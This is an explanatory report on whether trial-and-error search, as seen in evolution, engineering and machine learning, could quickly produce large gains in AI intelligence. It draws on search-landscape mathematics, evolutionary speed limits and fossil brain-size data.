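# Can trial-and-error search greatly improve a mind? Evidence from evolution, human engineering and machine learning

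## The question and the three kinds of search

Trial-and-error search is a way of improving something without first understanding it. The searcher makes a variant, scores it, keeps it if the score is good, and starts again from there. Biological evolution is the oldest case. Random changes to genes, followed by the death or reproduction of the animals that carried them, turned small-brained apes into people. Engineers have always worked partly by trial and error. For decades, programmers have also had computers generate and test designs, including designs for artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

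How much could trial-and-error search raise the intelligence of an AI system, and how fast? This question is part of an older dispute about machines that improve themselves. In late 2008, the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly. Evolution is relevant to that dispute because it is the only process known to have produced general intelligence where none existed before.

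### The terms, with a paper aeroplane

Suppose someone wants a paper aeroplane that flies as far as possible. The *design space* is the set of all possible designs of a given kind, here every way of folding one sheet. If a design consists of ten folds, and each fold can follow any of a hundred lines, there are 100^10, or 10^20, designs. Testing them all at one a minute would take more than ten thousand times the age of the universe.

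A *trial* is one candidate design, built or simulated and then scored. The *evaluator* is whatever does the scoring, such as a tape measure in a search for gliders that fly far. If a stopwatch replaced the tape measure, the search would favour gliders that stay up for a long time, regardless of how far they travel. The evaluator therefore determines what a search improves. This complicates any lesson from biology, because natural selection favours survival and reproduction rather than intelligence itself. Large brains spread only where their benefits to survival and reproduction outweighed their drawbacks.

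The *landscape* is the set of all designs, each with a score, arranged so that similar designs are neighbours. *Hill climbing* is the simplest way to search it. This means shifting one crease by a few millimetres, throwing the aeroplane, and keeping the change if it flies farther. The method works as long as better designs lie next to good ones. It stalls on a dart if every small change shortens the flight, even if a broad-winged glider twenty changes away would fly much farther.

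*Headroom* is the distance between the best design so far and the best possible one under stated limits (the same sheet, the same arm, no wind). *Returns to search* are how much each added unit of effort improves the design, and how that amount changes as designs get better. The first ten throws might add five metres and the next ten only one. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sets out a pessimistic case in which performance grows only with the logarithm of the work. Going from 10 throws to 100 would then add as many metres as going from 100 to 1,000, and each further gain of that size would take ten times as much work as the one before. He doubts that intelligence behaves like this, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* (an earlier, smaller-brained relative) to *Homo erectus*.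 He calls that comparison "incredibly oversimplified", however.

### Evolution, human tinkering and automated search

The essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* treats natural selection and human intelligence as two instances of one process that finds very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. Its example is a car, whose parts, if jumbled at random, would almost never form even a wheeled cart. Automated search over AI designs is a third instance, though the three differ in nearly every practical respect.

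| | Evolution | Human tinkering | Automated search over AI designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes, through mutation and sexual recombination | Whatever the maker can alter: shape, material, method | Network architecture, training method, program code |
| What scores a trial | Survival and number of offspring | The maker's judgement, a test rig, customers | A benchmark or another automatic test |
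| How long a trial takes | A generation: under an hour for fast bacteria, over twenty years for people | Seconds for a paper aeroplane, years for an airliner | Seconds for a tiny program, weeks or months for a large model |
| What the next trial inherits | Genes; most of what an animal learned dies with it | Drawings, written records, skills, the object itself | The best designs and their scores; trained networks too, if the search reuses them |
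| Can the searcher look ahead? | No | Yes, as far as the maker understands the problem | Not in blind search; to some extent where a model predicts what will help |

*Blind search* makes changes without using any knowledge of what is likely to help. In *guided search*, a person or a model uses knowledge of the problem to propose changes. Most real cases fall somewhere between the two, since even a child adjusting a paper aeroplane knows that some changes, such as crumpling it, won't help.

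Looking ahead lets a designer go through stages that don't work. A mechanic can leave an engine in pieces for a month on the way to a better one, but each stage in a species' evolution has to be a living animal that breeds about as well as its rivals. This partly explains why, as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* describes, natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design while a programmer produces a machine with a hundred interdependent elements in an afternoon. The comparison somewhat overstates the programmer's speed, because the programmer also relies on years of schooling, other people's written work, and a brain that evolution had already built.

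A similar caution applies to a figure sometimes given for the speed of machine evolution. A reply to the LessWrong post *The structure of exploration and exploitation* cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machine evolution runs about ten million times faster than organic evolution did. At that rate, fifty years of engineering would match 500 million years of animal life. But the reply adds that machines have people to copy from, so the figure describes guided work from a finished example and can't be used as the speed of a blind search that starts from nothing.

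### Searching for a design and learning within one

A cat learns all its life, and that learning is lost when it dies. Its genes, which differ very slightly from its parents' genes, survive in its offspring, and over many generations such differences add up to a different kind of brain. These are two processes of improvement, one inside the other. The outer process searches over designs, and the inner process is a single design learning from its experience.

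AI has the same nesting of one search inside another. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Learning within a design happens in a training run, which changes the weights step by step so that the network makes fewer errors on its data. The design includes the network's size and wiring, the rule that adjusts the weights, and the choice of data. Searching over designs takes a lot of computation because scoring each candidate requires at least part of a training run, which is itself a search.

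Learning within a design is easy to confuse with the outer search that found the design. If a program goes from hopeless to superb at a game during one training run, that shows what its design can learn, but not how hard it was to find that design or how hard it would be to find a better one. Conversely, an animal's apparent cleverness may come from a long outer search with very little learning inside it, because evolution encoded some finished skills directly in the genome. Beavers do not work out dams from first principles, and *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* remarks that a beaver could not work out how to build a beehive.

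Human culture falls between the levels. Language and writing preserve what people learn after they die, so knowledge accumulates almost as genes do, but much faster. The brain itself has stayed roughly the same. The same essay points out that living people have the same main brain structures as the first farmers, and it calls the brain a "protected" level, which runs in the background while everything built on top of it changes. In AI, both engineers and programs can change that level, including the architecture and the learning rule, as readily as they can change the data.

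### The inference under test

People have used this material to make a simple argument for expecting a great deal from search. Parts of the argument appear in many places, usually without the links between them made explicit. The full argument has four steps.

1. Evolution, a blind search, produced large gains in intelligence.
2. Improvements to minds therefore cannot be too rare in the design space, or too hard to reach, for trial and error to find them.
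3. Room remains above present minds, because nothing made evolution stop at the best possible design.
4. A faster search could therefore find further large improvements soon.

The second and third steps appear together in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a sceptical essay that was on the discussion forum LessWrong by November 2011. It reports the view that the space of minds must be large if evolution could stumble on general intelligence, and that evolution "simply went with the first that came along". The fourth step comes from a reader's reply, preserved with a copy of the essay titled *why i am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*. The reader wrote that evolution made intelligence by trial and error, and that further improvement "could use the same method, just faster".

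"Not too rare" in the second step can be expressed as a number of trials. Suppose evolution needed N trials for some gain, and a new search runs r trials a year, each worth e of evolution's because the searcher chooses them better. The new search then needs roughly N/(r × e) years. For illustration, let N be 10^15 and r be a million. A blind search, with e equal to 1, takes a billion years. If each trial is worth a million of evolution's, the search takes a thousand years, and raising r a thousandfold as well cuts that to one year. Evolution's success shows that N is finite for the gains it made, at least on Earth. It does not show that N is small or that the next gain would take no more trials than the last, and all of step four depends on both.

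"Large" and "soon" also need defining. *summary against the singularity hypothesis*, a forum post about a sceptical paper by David Thorstad, describes the strongest version of the claim: within years or months at the most, AI becomes many times more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "Many times" is hard to define because intelligence has no agreed unit. Here, a large gain means one comparable to the difference between chimpanzees and people, or one that would put a system far ahead of the best human experts across most intellectual work. A few more points on a test do not qualify, and neither does a gain in *algorithmic efficiency* by itself. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation an AI method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. A method that does the same job with a tenth of the computation is a real improvement, but whether the saving also leads to new abilities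 is a separate empirical question.

In this report, "rapid" means within a few years of the start of the search. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a looser standard of a century of technological progress in a decade. A search that took fifty years to produce a mind far beyond any human one would be a large success, but not a rapid one. Evidence that a search can produce such a large improvement often doesn't show how long it would take.

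### Good's argument

Good (1965) made the best-known argument for runaway improvement in machine intelligence without mentioning trial and error. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates the argument as a chain in which each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines.

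Good, a statistician, wrote that people would need to know more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design the first machine in the chain. The inference from evolution does not depend on such knowledge, since the first brains evolved without anyone understanding how they worked. If the inference is sound, ignorance about how minds work is no great obstacle, provided that each trial takes few resources and the evaluator is good.

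Both arguments leave open how much each machine would improve on the last. A machine somewhat better than people at design might build a better successor, but each gain might be smaller than the one before, until design ability levels off. Yudkowsky therefore asks whether using improved thinking to improve thinking further yields enough to keep the process going. He quotes Chalmers's name for the premise that would ensure this, the "proportionality thesis" that a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Good did not argue for that premise. This feedback could also speed up trial-and-error search, if better AI proposes better trials, but the four-step inference does not depend on the feedback.

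### The objection from luck

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* grants that intelligence has goals, thinks ahead, jumps gaps in the landscape, runs direct experiments and borrows other designers' solutions, and that evolution does none of this. But it argues that evolution and intelligence "both rely on dumb luck" to make discoveries that no one knew were there to be made, and that a dramatic improvement in intelligence would depend on such discoveries.

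The argument depends more on a second claim. The essay compares intelligence to a searchlight that picks out undiscovered things in the dark. More intelligence means a brighter light, but the remaining discoveries may also lie further and further apart. If b is the reach of the beam and g is the gap to the next discovery, an explosion requires b to grow faster than g, round after round, and the author sees no reason to expect that. *The structure of exploration and exploitation* makes a related point, that the space of minds should shrink with every improvement and new solutions should take longer to stumble upon. More precisely, the share of the design space that beats the current best can only fall as the best improves, while the space itself stays the same size.

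The supporting evidence is thin. *The structure of exploration and exploitation* quotes a finding that groups which spread information efficiently do better on complex problems at first but worse in the long run, because everyone soon converges on the same solution. That is a reason to keep a search varied, and a programmer can make an automated search as varied as they like. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* also argues that engineers have not clearly beaten evolution even at flight, because a harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight and outmanoeuvres any cargo aircraft. Readers objected that small things are stronger for their weight than large ones, however well they are designed. Another of the essay's challenges, to explain why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from only the rules, is now out of date. A later reply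 notes that one since has, though it learned within a design that people had made.

Luck on its own is also a weak argument against the value of speed. If novelty comes from lucky trials, a computer that runs a million trials in the time a laboratory runs ten has far more chances to find it. The objection is much harder to dismiss when it concerns the spacing of discoveries, because it then amounts to the claim that returns to search fall faster than the power of the search rises. Thorstad's argument that the easiest discoveries are made first is similar. No one in the LessWrong exchange measured the spacing, which depends heavily on the shape of the landscape, and there are definite mathematical results about how that shape affects search.

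## What the mathematics of search says about vast design spaces

A vast design space doesn't necessarily mean poor returns to search, as a search for a string of zeros and ones shows. The opposite view is common. It underlies the pessimistic case that Yudkowsky sets out, in which most search spaces are "exponentially vast", the easy finds run out quickly, and gains grow only with the logarithm of the work. Reinvesting the gains would then hardly help. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, and if a system added this gain to its million units of work and began again, its next gain would be only about 0.00001 higher. Returns to search over minds may still turn out to be that poor.

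### One space, five landscapes

Suppose a searcher has to find a secret string of 100 bits, each of them 0 or 1. There are 2^100 possible strings, or about 10^30. A searcher who guesses whole strings at random, and learns only whether each guess is right, needs about that many trials on average.

If the evaluator now returns the number of correct bits, the searcher can start from a random string, flip one randomly chosen bit at a time, and keep each change unless it lowers the score. *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake* (Doerr and Doerr, 2013) proves that a string of n bits then takes n·H(n/2) − 1/2 trials on average, with an error that vanishes as n grows. Here H(n/2) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n/2). For 100 bits, the formula gives about 449 trials. When k of the 100 bits are still wrong, a random flip corrects one with a chance of k in 100, so the next gain takes 100/k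 trials on average. A random string starts with about 50 wrong bits, and adding the waits from k = 50 down to k = 1 gives about 450 trials, close to the formula's result.

Long searches are rare. According to a bound in *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018), the chance that a search on n bits needs more than n ln n + εn trials is at most e^−ε. With 100 bits and ε = 3, at least 95% of searches finish within about 760 trials. Doubling the string to 200 bits squares the number of possible strings, to about 10^60, but only raises the average from 449 trials to about 1,037.

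Doerr and Doerr's proof covers every landscape on which correcting a bit raises the score regardless of the other bits, even if one bit counts a thousand times as much as another. Hill climbing works poorly when bits count only in combination. The table shows how the same method performs in the same space of 10^30 strings as the scoring rule changes.

| Scoring rule for the 100 bits | Average number of trials for hill climbing |
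|---|---|
| One point for each correct bit | About 450 |
| One point for each block of 10 bits that is entirely correct | About 34,000 |
| One point for each block of 20 bits that is entirely correct | About 13 million |
| One point for the perfect string, nothing for any other | About 10^30 |
| One point for each *wrong* bit, but 101 points for the perfect string | Practically never succeeds |

The length of the search depends largely on how many bits must be right at once before the score changes. Each bit added to a block roughly doubles the work. When only the perfect string scores, all other strings get the same score, so hill climbing wanders at random and does no better than guessing. Under the last rule it does worse than guessing, because the score leads it away from the answer to a string with every bit wrong, where flipping any single bit lowers the score.

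### Why no method works everywhere

A method that tries the exact opposite of any string it gets stuck on would beat hill climbing on the last rule. But Wolpert and Macready proved in 1997 that no method can be better on every landscape. Their no-free-lunch theorems show that all search methods that never repeat a trial perform equally well on average over all possible ways of assigning scores to a finite set of designs. On that average, hill climbing does no better than random guessing or a method that deliberately moves to worse designs.

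An example with three designs, A, B and C, shows why. Each design scores either 0 or 1, so there are eight possible landscapes. If a searcher tests A and finds that it scores 1, four landscapes remain possible. B scores 1 in two of them, and so does C. The result for A therefore gives no information about where to look next, and no rule for choosing between B and C can have an advantage on average. The same counting works for any number of designs.

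The theorem averages over all possible landscapes, and in almost all of them a design's score is unrelated to the scores of its neighbours. Real problems are not a random sample of these landscapes. In biology and engineering, physical processes produce the scores, and they usually give similar designs similar scores. Lengthening a wing by a millimetre, for example, changes its lift only slightly. The theorem's average doesn't apply to problems with this kind of structure, and some search methods work better on them than others.

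Structure alone doesn't guarantee a successful search, however. A combination lock is simple and orderly, yet a combination with one wrong digit leaves it as shut as any other wrong combination. The theorems therefore don't settle which kind of landscape minds have. Evolution provides some evidence, because a blind search would have got nowhere on a patternless landscape. Its success implies that the genomes it passed through lay on a landscape with usable structure. AI programs form a different space, in which different designs are neighbours, and it may be rougher or smoother.

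### Rugged landscapes and level ridges

Most landscapes of interest probably lie between the smooth bit-counting rule and the combination lock. In the late 1980s, the biologist Stuart Kauffman built the NK model, which covers the whole range with one adjustable number, K. A genome has N sites, each with two possible states. Each site's contribution to the score depends on its own state and the states of K other sites. For each site, the model assigns every combination of those states a random contribution between 0 and 1. The genome's score is the average of the N contributions.

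With K = 0, every site has a better state regardless of the others, so the landscape has a single peak. Hill climbing reaches it in about 450 trials when N is 100. With K = 99, flipping any one bit changes all 100 contributions, so neighbouring genomes have unrelated scores. One genome in 101 scores higher than all 100 of its neighbours, which makes it a peak. There are therefore more than 10^28 peaks, and hill climbing gets stuck on one after a handful of steps. Most of these peaks are poor. A typical one scores about 0.57, compared with 0.50 for an average genome and about 0.8 for the best.

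Intermediate values of K give landscapes with many peaks but also some order. At low K, the highest peaks tend to lie near one another, so finding a good peak gives a searcher a clue to where better ones are. A design team faces the same problem when its product has many parts that affect one another, and keeping those parts independent amounts to lowering K.

The NK model probably exaggerates how easily a search gets stuck, because no two of its genomes have the same score. Ties are common in biology, where many changes to a gene have no effect on the animal. The evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner has studied neutral networks, which are large sets of genotypes that produce the same result and are connected by single mutations. A population can drift along such a network without becoming less fit. As it drifts, different designs come within one mutation's reach, and some of them may be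 better, so a population that seemed stuck on a peak may still be able to improve.

Hill climbing solves the bit string with blocks of ten in about 34,000 trials only because it keeps changes that leave the score the same. The bits of an unfinished block can then vary freely until all ten happen to be right. A search that accepted only strict improvements would usually never leave the starting string. Wagner's examples of neutral networks come from RNA, proteins and the chemistry of metabolism, where computers can check very large numbers of variants. No one has mapped a neutral network for brains, so its extent is a guess.

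### How gains run out

Even on the smoothest landscape, later improvements take more trials than earlier ones, because fewer mistakes remain and a random change is more likely to spoil something that already works. In the 100-bit search, correcting the first 25 of the 50 wrong bits takes about 68 trials. Correcting the other 25 takes about 380, including 100 for the last bit alone.

The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher described the same effect in 1930 for traits that vary continuously, such as the length of a bone. He treated an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of n traits, at a distance d from the best possible combination. A mutation moves the point a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if the new point is closer to the optimum. Let u be the share of the movement that points straight at the optimum, so that u is 1 for a direct hit and 0 for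 a sideways move. The squared distance changes from d² to d² − 2dru + r², which is an improvement only if u is greater than r/2d. In a space of many dimensions, u follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The chance that the mutation helps is therefore

1 − Φ(r√n/2d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

For an organism with 100 traits and mutations of size 0.1, 31% of mutations help at distance 1 from the optimum, 16% at distance 0.5 and 2.3% at distance 0.25. Adding traits also lowers the share. With 10,000 traits, only about three mutations in ten million help at distance 1, because nearly all random directions are nearly perpendicular to the direction of the optimum. Training a neural network mostly avoids this problem, since calculus gives the gradient, the direction of fastest improvement.

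A searcher who can make smaller changes can keep the success rate from falling. At distance 0.25, mutations of size 0.025 again help 31% of the time, but each moves the organism only a quarter as far. Halving the remaining distance then takes about the same number of trials each time, but each halving yields half as much progress as the last. This slowdown follows from the assumption in Fisher's model that the organism approaches a fixed optimum. How fast returns fall in the model therefore depends on how far away that optimum is. If the best possible mind is very far from any present one, d is large and gains could continue at nearly the same rate for a long time.

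Some searches draw each candidate independently of earlier ones and keep the best, as a company might when it commissions many unrelated prototypes. The chance that a draw sets a new record depends only on how many draws came before it, whatever the kind of score. The tenth draw has a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Adding up these chances gives, on average, about 7.5 records in a thousand draws and about 14.4 in a million, so a thousand times as many draws yields only about seven more improvements.

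The size of the improvements depends on how common extreme scores are. As scores increase, they become rare very quickly in a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve or the exponential distribution, but remain fairly common in a fat-tailed one. The table gives the score that one draw in N exceeds, which is roughly the best score to expect from N draws.

| Distribution and unit of score | Best of 1,000 draws | Best of 1,000,000 draws |
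|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Exponential, in multiples of the mean | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Power law with exponent 2, in multiples of the lowest score | 32 | 1,000 |

The best score grows like log N for the exponential distribution, which matches the pessimistic rule Yudkowsky described. It grows like the square root of N for this power law, so a thousandfold increase in draws multiplies the best score by about 32. Economists have used such models to explain why industrial costs fall as they do with experience.

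No one knows which row applies to minds, partly because the answer depends on the unit. The power-law row is the exponential row on a different scale. Halving 6.9 and 13.8 and raising e to the results gives 32 and 1,000. The same search might seem to have poor returns when the score is the logarithm of an ability, and excellent returns when the score is the ability itself. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so a claim that its returns are logarithmic means little until someone says what the score measures.

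### What limits natural selection

These results assume that the searcher always keeps a better design once it finds one. Natural selection is much less reliable, because a single animal with a useful new gene may die by accident before it breeds. If the gene gives its carriers a fraction s more offspring, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2s, by a standard approximation. A gene with a 3% advantage (s = 0.03) therefore disappears about 94% of the time, and the same mutation has to occur about 17 times on average before it spreads.

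In Fisher's model, very small mutations are the most likely to help, but chance eliminates nearly all of them because their advantage is so slight. The geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that medium-sized mutations should therefore contribute most to adaptation. A gene with no advantage can also take over, but in a simple population of N individuals its chance is only 1 in N (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022, *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*). In a population of 500,000, a 3% advantage multiplies that chance by 30,000.

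Even a gene that succeeds spreads slowly. It takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, or 875 generations for a 3% advantage (s) in a population of 500,000 (N). With human generations of 25 years, that is about 22,000 years for one improvement. An engineer who finds a better design can copy it into every new machine at once. Even a blind search on a computer would therefore lose fewer of the improvements it finds than evolution does, although it would still lose some small gains if its evaluations were noisy.

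Several researchers have tried to calculate a maximum speed for evolution by counting information. One bit of information halves the number of possibilities. The essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom all but two must die or fail to breed to keep the population stable. Going from 16 to two takes three halvings, so selection can supply at most three bits per generation in this case. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends the general form of this limit, log₂(N/2) bits per generation for N offspring per pair. This total covers all of an animal's traits, and Worden expects the brain's share to be under one bit.

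The physicist David MacKay reached a very different conclusion in 1999. In his model, a genome consists of G bits that are each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and then the less fit half dies. The population gains up to about one bit per generation if new variation comes only from mutation, but it can gain on the order of √G bits if parents also mix their genes. For a genome of 100 million bits, that would be about 10,000 bits per generation.

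Sex makes such a difference because it renews the variation among individuals after each round of deaths. The number of good bits varies among individuals by roughly √G, so removing the lower half raises the average by an amount of that order. Mixing the survivors' genes then creates new variation of about the same width. Without mixing, useful mutations compete because they arise in different lineages and selection cannot favour them together, as *Analytic approach to the evolutionary effects of genetic exchange* explains. In *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, Cohen and Kessler simulated bacteria that pick up genes from their surroundings and found that this dramatically sped up evolution in populations of intermediate size. Their landscape was smooth and additive, like MacKay's.

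Worden objects that no real organism has such a landscape. He argues that fitness is "at the very least" a product of the effects of many genes, because a chain of chemical reactions works only if every enzyme in it works. But MacKay's result would still hold if fitness were a product, because his rule for who survives depends only on how individuals rank, and a product of positive numbers ranks them in the same order as the sum of their logarithms. The result would fail only for combinations in which one wrong part stops the whole from working. Such combinations do exist, since a misfolded protein may not function at all, so the dispute is about how common they are.

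Worden also gives an example in which a new sense organ requires 40 bits of design. The chance that all 40 are right at once is about one in 10^12, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten stages of four bits, with each stage adding 2% to fitness. At the start of a stage, one animal in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and the descendants of these animals need about 130 generations to make up half the population. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, or about 0.03 bits per generation. Worden sees no way for sex to speed this up, but if the ten improvements do not depend on one another, mixing genes allows all ten to spread during the same 130 generations.

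Hledík and colleagues derive a more general limit that does not assume additive fitness. The information a population gains in a generation cannot exceed its size, N, multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies within it, or twice that when selection acts on both parents. Selection comes closest to this limit when it acts weakly on many genes. Very strong selection may yield as little as one bit where weak selection could yield N bits, because it mostly makes a gene spread faster and does little to raise the chance that the gene takes over the population. Earlier limits, including Worden's, were stricter because they ignored chance and so described only strong selection. Watkins similarly finds in *Precision of adaptation* that sexual evolution has a much higher capacity than asexual evolution, provided that the genome spreads its information across many genes.

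Sex also affects how much information a genome can keep as harmful mutations constantly erode it. If mating is random and selection perfectly removes the least fit, the amount a genome can support grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate would quadruple the amount, according to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 freely mixing genes and a 1% advantage for each good variant. Selection maintained 88 bits of information, even though fitness varied very little between individuals.

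The most useful part of their paper for computer search is a remark about genetic algorithms, programs that breed and select candidate designs. The maximum information gained per generation rises in proportion to the number of candidates. Selecting too harshly speeds up progress at first but reduces it in the long run, because it uses up the variety in the population.

Worden's stricter limit of a tenth of a bit per generation allows at most 10 million bits of brain design, a little over a megabyte, over the perhaps 100 million generations that animals have had brains. The rapid growth of the human brain took only the last two million years, so Worden concludes that at most a few percent of the total design separates people from other primates. The rest of the difference would come from making more of the same circuits. If this is right, a large gain in intelligence can require very little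 new design. But the figures depend on a limit that Hledík and colleagues show is not general, and even a small amount of design can be hard to find. Blind search can find 24 bits in about 74 trials if each bit helps separately, but it needs about 17 million if they help only together.

### The luck objection again

The luck objection is that improvements to intelligence depend on lucky discoveries, which may get further and further apart. On a smooth landscape, the success of a single trial depends on luck, but the success of the whole search does not. Nobody can predict which flip of the 100-bit string will help, but at least 19 searches in 20 finish within 760 trials.

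The objection is right about landscapes with gaps. Suppose a searcher is stuck on a 100-bit string that can be improved only by flipping one particular set of bits all at once. There are about 160,000 ways to flip three bits, 75 million ways to flip five, and 17 trillion ways to flip ten. A million trials are enough to test every change of up to three bits, but a million times as many are enough only for changes of up to eight. The size of the gap a blind search can cross therefore grows very slowly with the number of trials. If each discovery required flipping just two more bits than the one before, a millionfold increase in speed would be used up within three discoveries.

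For the same reason, evolution cannot have crossed many wide gaps. Worden estimates a chance of about one in 2,000 that a single event produces 24 bits of useful new brain design in a human population of about 10,000. He uses this estimate to reject the theory that language arose in one sudden step. That rejection is too hasty, because each generation might offer another chance, and 2,000 generations take only about 50,000 years. But every extra bit halves the odds, so evolution could not have made much larger leaps. The route from apes to people must have consisted mainly of small useful steps and neutral drift, which counts against the idea that intelligence had to wait for a series of extremely lucky events. This argument does not measure the gaps beyond the human brain.

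A blind searcher's reach is limited by its trials, but the searchlight comparison allows for a searcher whose reach grows as it improves. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by niplav, simulates this case. The program moves across an artificial landscape of up to 43 million points, where height stands for intelligence. At each step it climbs to a higher neighbour if there is one, then checks every point in a surrounding box that gets larger as the program climbs. In nine of the 14 runs, its intelligence jumped after the first step. In one run the height went from 11 to 79, 173 and 246 in successive steps, then stopped rising.

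So runaway growth and an early halt are both possible when reach increases with height. We can't tell from the simulation which is more likely for real minds. niplav generated the landscape with a method for drawing realistic mountains, and its heights probably differ far less than the abilities of real algorithms do. They later wrote that they no longer endorsed the work very much.

Knowledge extends a search's reach far more than speed does. The searcher who needs to flip ten particular bits out of 100 has 17 trillion possible changes to test. Someone who already knew which ten bits mattered, but not how to set them, would have only 1,024 settings to test. In the formula N/(r × e), each of those trials is worth about 17 billion blind ones. The sceptical essay's case therefore depends on how much a designer can learn about which parts of a mind matter, and on whether that knowledge grows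 as fast as the gaps do.

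## What the fossil record and living animals show about gains in intelligence

If minds become much harder to improve as they get better, the human lineage is a good place to look for the slowdown. Over about seven million years, its brains grew from slightly smaller than a chimpanzee's to more than three times that size. Fossils show fairly well how much brains grew, but they provide much less evidence about why.

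### The hominid series

The table gives average brain volumes from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023). They are based on endocranial volume, the volume of the space inside the braincase. Living chimpanzees average 405 millilitres (ml).

| Species | When it lived | Average volume (ml) | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | About 7 million years ago | 360–370 | 1 |
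| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | Over 2 million to about 1.5 million years ago | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | About 1.6–1.5 million years ago | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | About 1.3 million to 110,000 years ago | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | About 600,000–200,000 years ago | 1,227 | 6 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | About 175,000 years ago, perhaps earlier, to 40,000 years ago | 1,415 | 25 |
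| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | Upper Palaeolithic | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | Today | 1,330 | Over 500 |

These species do not form a single line of ancestors and descendants. Several lived at the same time, and the largest *Homo erectus* skull in the sample (1,225 ml) is bigger than the smallest Neanderthal one (1,172 ml). Some small-brained species also survived very late. *Homo naledi*, with a brain of about 512 ml, lived around 300,000 years ago, and *Homo floresiensis*, with one of 426 ml, lived around 100,000 years ago.

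The growth in brain size was uneven. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies covering 233 fossils. It found that brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stayed about the same until about 700,000 years ago, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. Since the Ice Age, average brain size has fallen by about 11%.

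Brain volume is only a rough guide to what a brain could do. Even the measurements are uncertain, and two methods gave 870 and 959 ml for the same Javanese skull. Researchers usually don't know how heavy the animal was, and skulls don't preserve the number of neurons or their wiring. Brain volume also matches the archaeological record only loosely. Australopiths, the small-brained group that includes *Australopithecus*, were making stone tools before 2.8 million years ago, with no matching growth in their brains. *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with an ape-sized brain, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. But throwing spears, tools with handles and built shelters first appear during the time of the larger-brained *Homo heidelbergensis*.

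Volume may also understate the change. *Fossil skulls reveal that blood flow rate to the brain increased faster* estimates blood flow from the holes in the skull through which the main arteries passed. Across 12 species, flow rose in proportion to brain volume raised to the power of 1.41, so a brain three times as large received nearly five times as much blood.

### Why growing brains suggest that thinking kept paying

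Yudkowsky uses this record to argue that the returns to intelligence had not collapsed by the time humans appeared. He starts from the fact that the brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Natural selection should divide the body's energy so that an extra unit helps reproduction about as much in the brain as in the immune system. If it helped more in the immune system, animals that moved energy there would leave more offspring.

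Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy. If extra thinking is worth little, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. If extra thinking is worth a lot, the brain should grow, because each unit of brain tissue now produces more of it. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox. For example, more efficient lamps can raise total spending on light. Because hominid brains grew, Yudkowsky infers that better neural algorithms had made brain tissue a better use of energy, and that neither the value of extra thinking nor the amount of thinking gained from extra neurons was falling steeply.

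This assumes that the algorithms did improve. Yudkowsky argues that they did because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so humans would have evolved from *Australopithecus* sooner if a larger brain had been enough. But a shortage of energy could also have kept brains small until food became richer. *Shrunken Social Brains?* describes diet as the main predictor of brain size in primates, and cooking as a source of the extra energy. The neuroscientists Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated that a person living on an ape's raw diet would have to feed for more than nine hours a day.

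Richer food weakens the claim about algorithms more than the claim about returns. An animal can use extra calories for fat, muscle or offspring, and selection should favour using them for a larger brain only if a larger brain is useful. This seems to have happened repeatedly, since Tattersall and colleagues count at least three separate lineages of *Homo* in which brains grew. But growth was not inevitable. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* (Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues, 2010) compared 37 living and 23 extinct primates and found that brains had shrunk along several branches.

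Larger bodies explain part of the increase in brain size, but *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* finds that brain size rose steeply relative to body size when *Homo* appeared about 2.5 million years ago. This counts against another objection, made in *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities*, that brains merely grew along with bodies.

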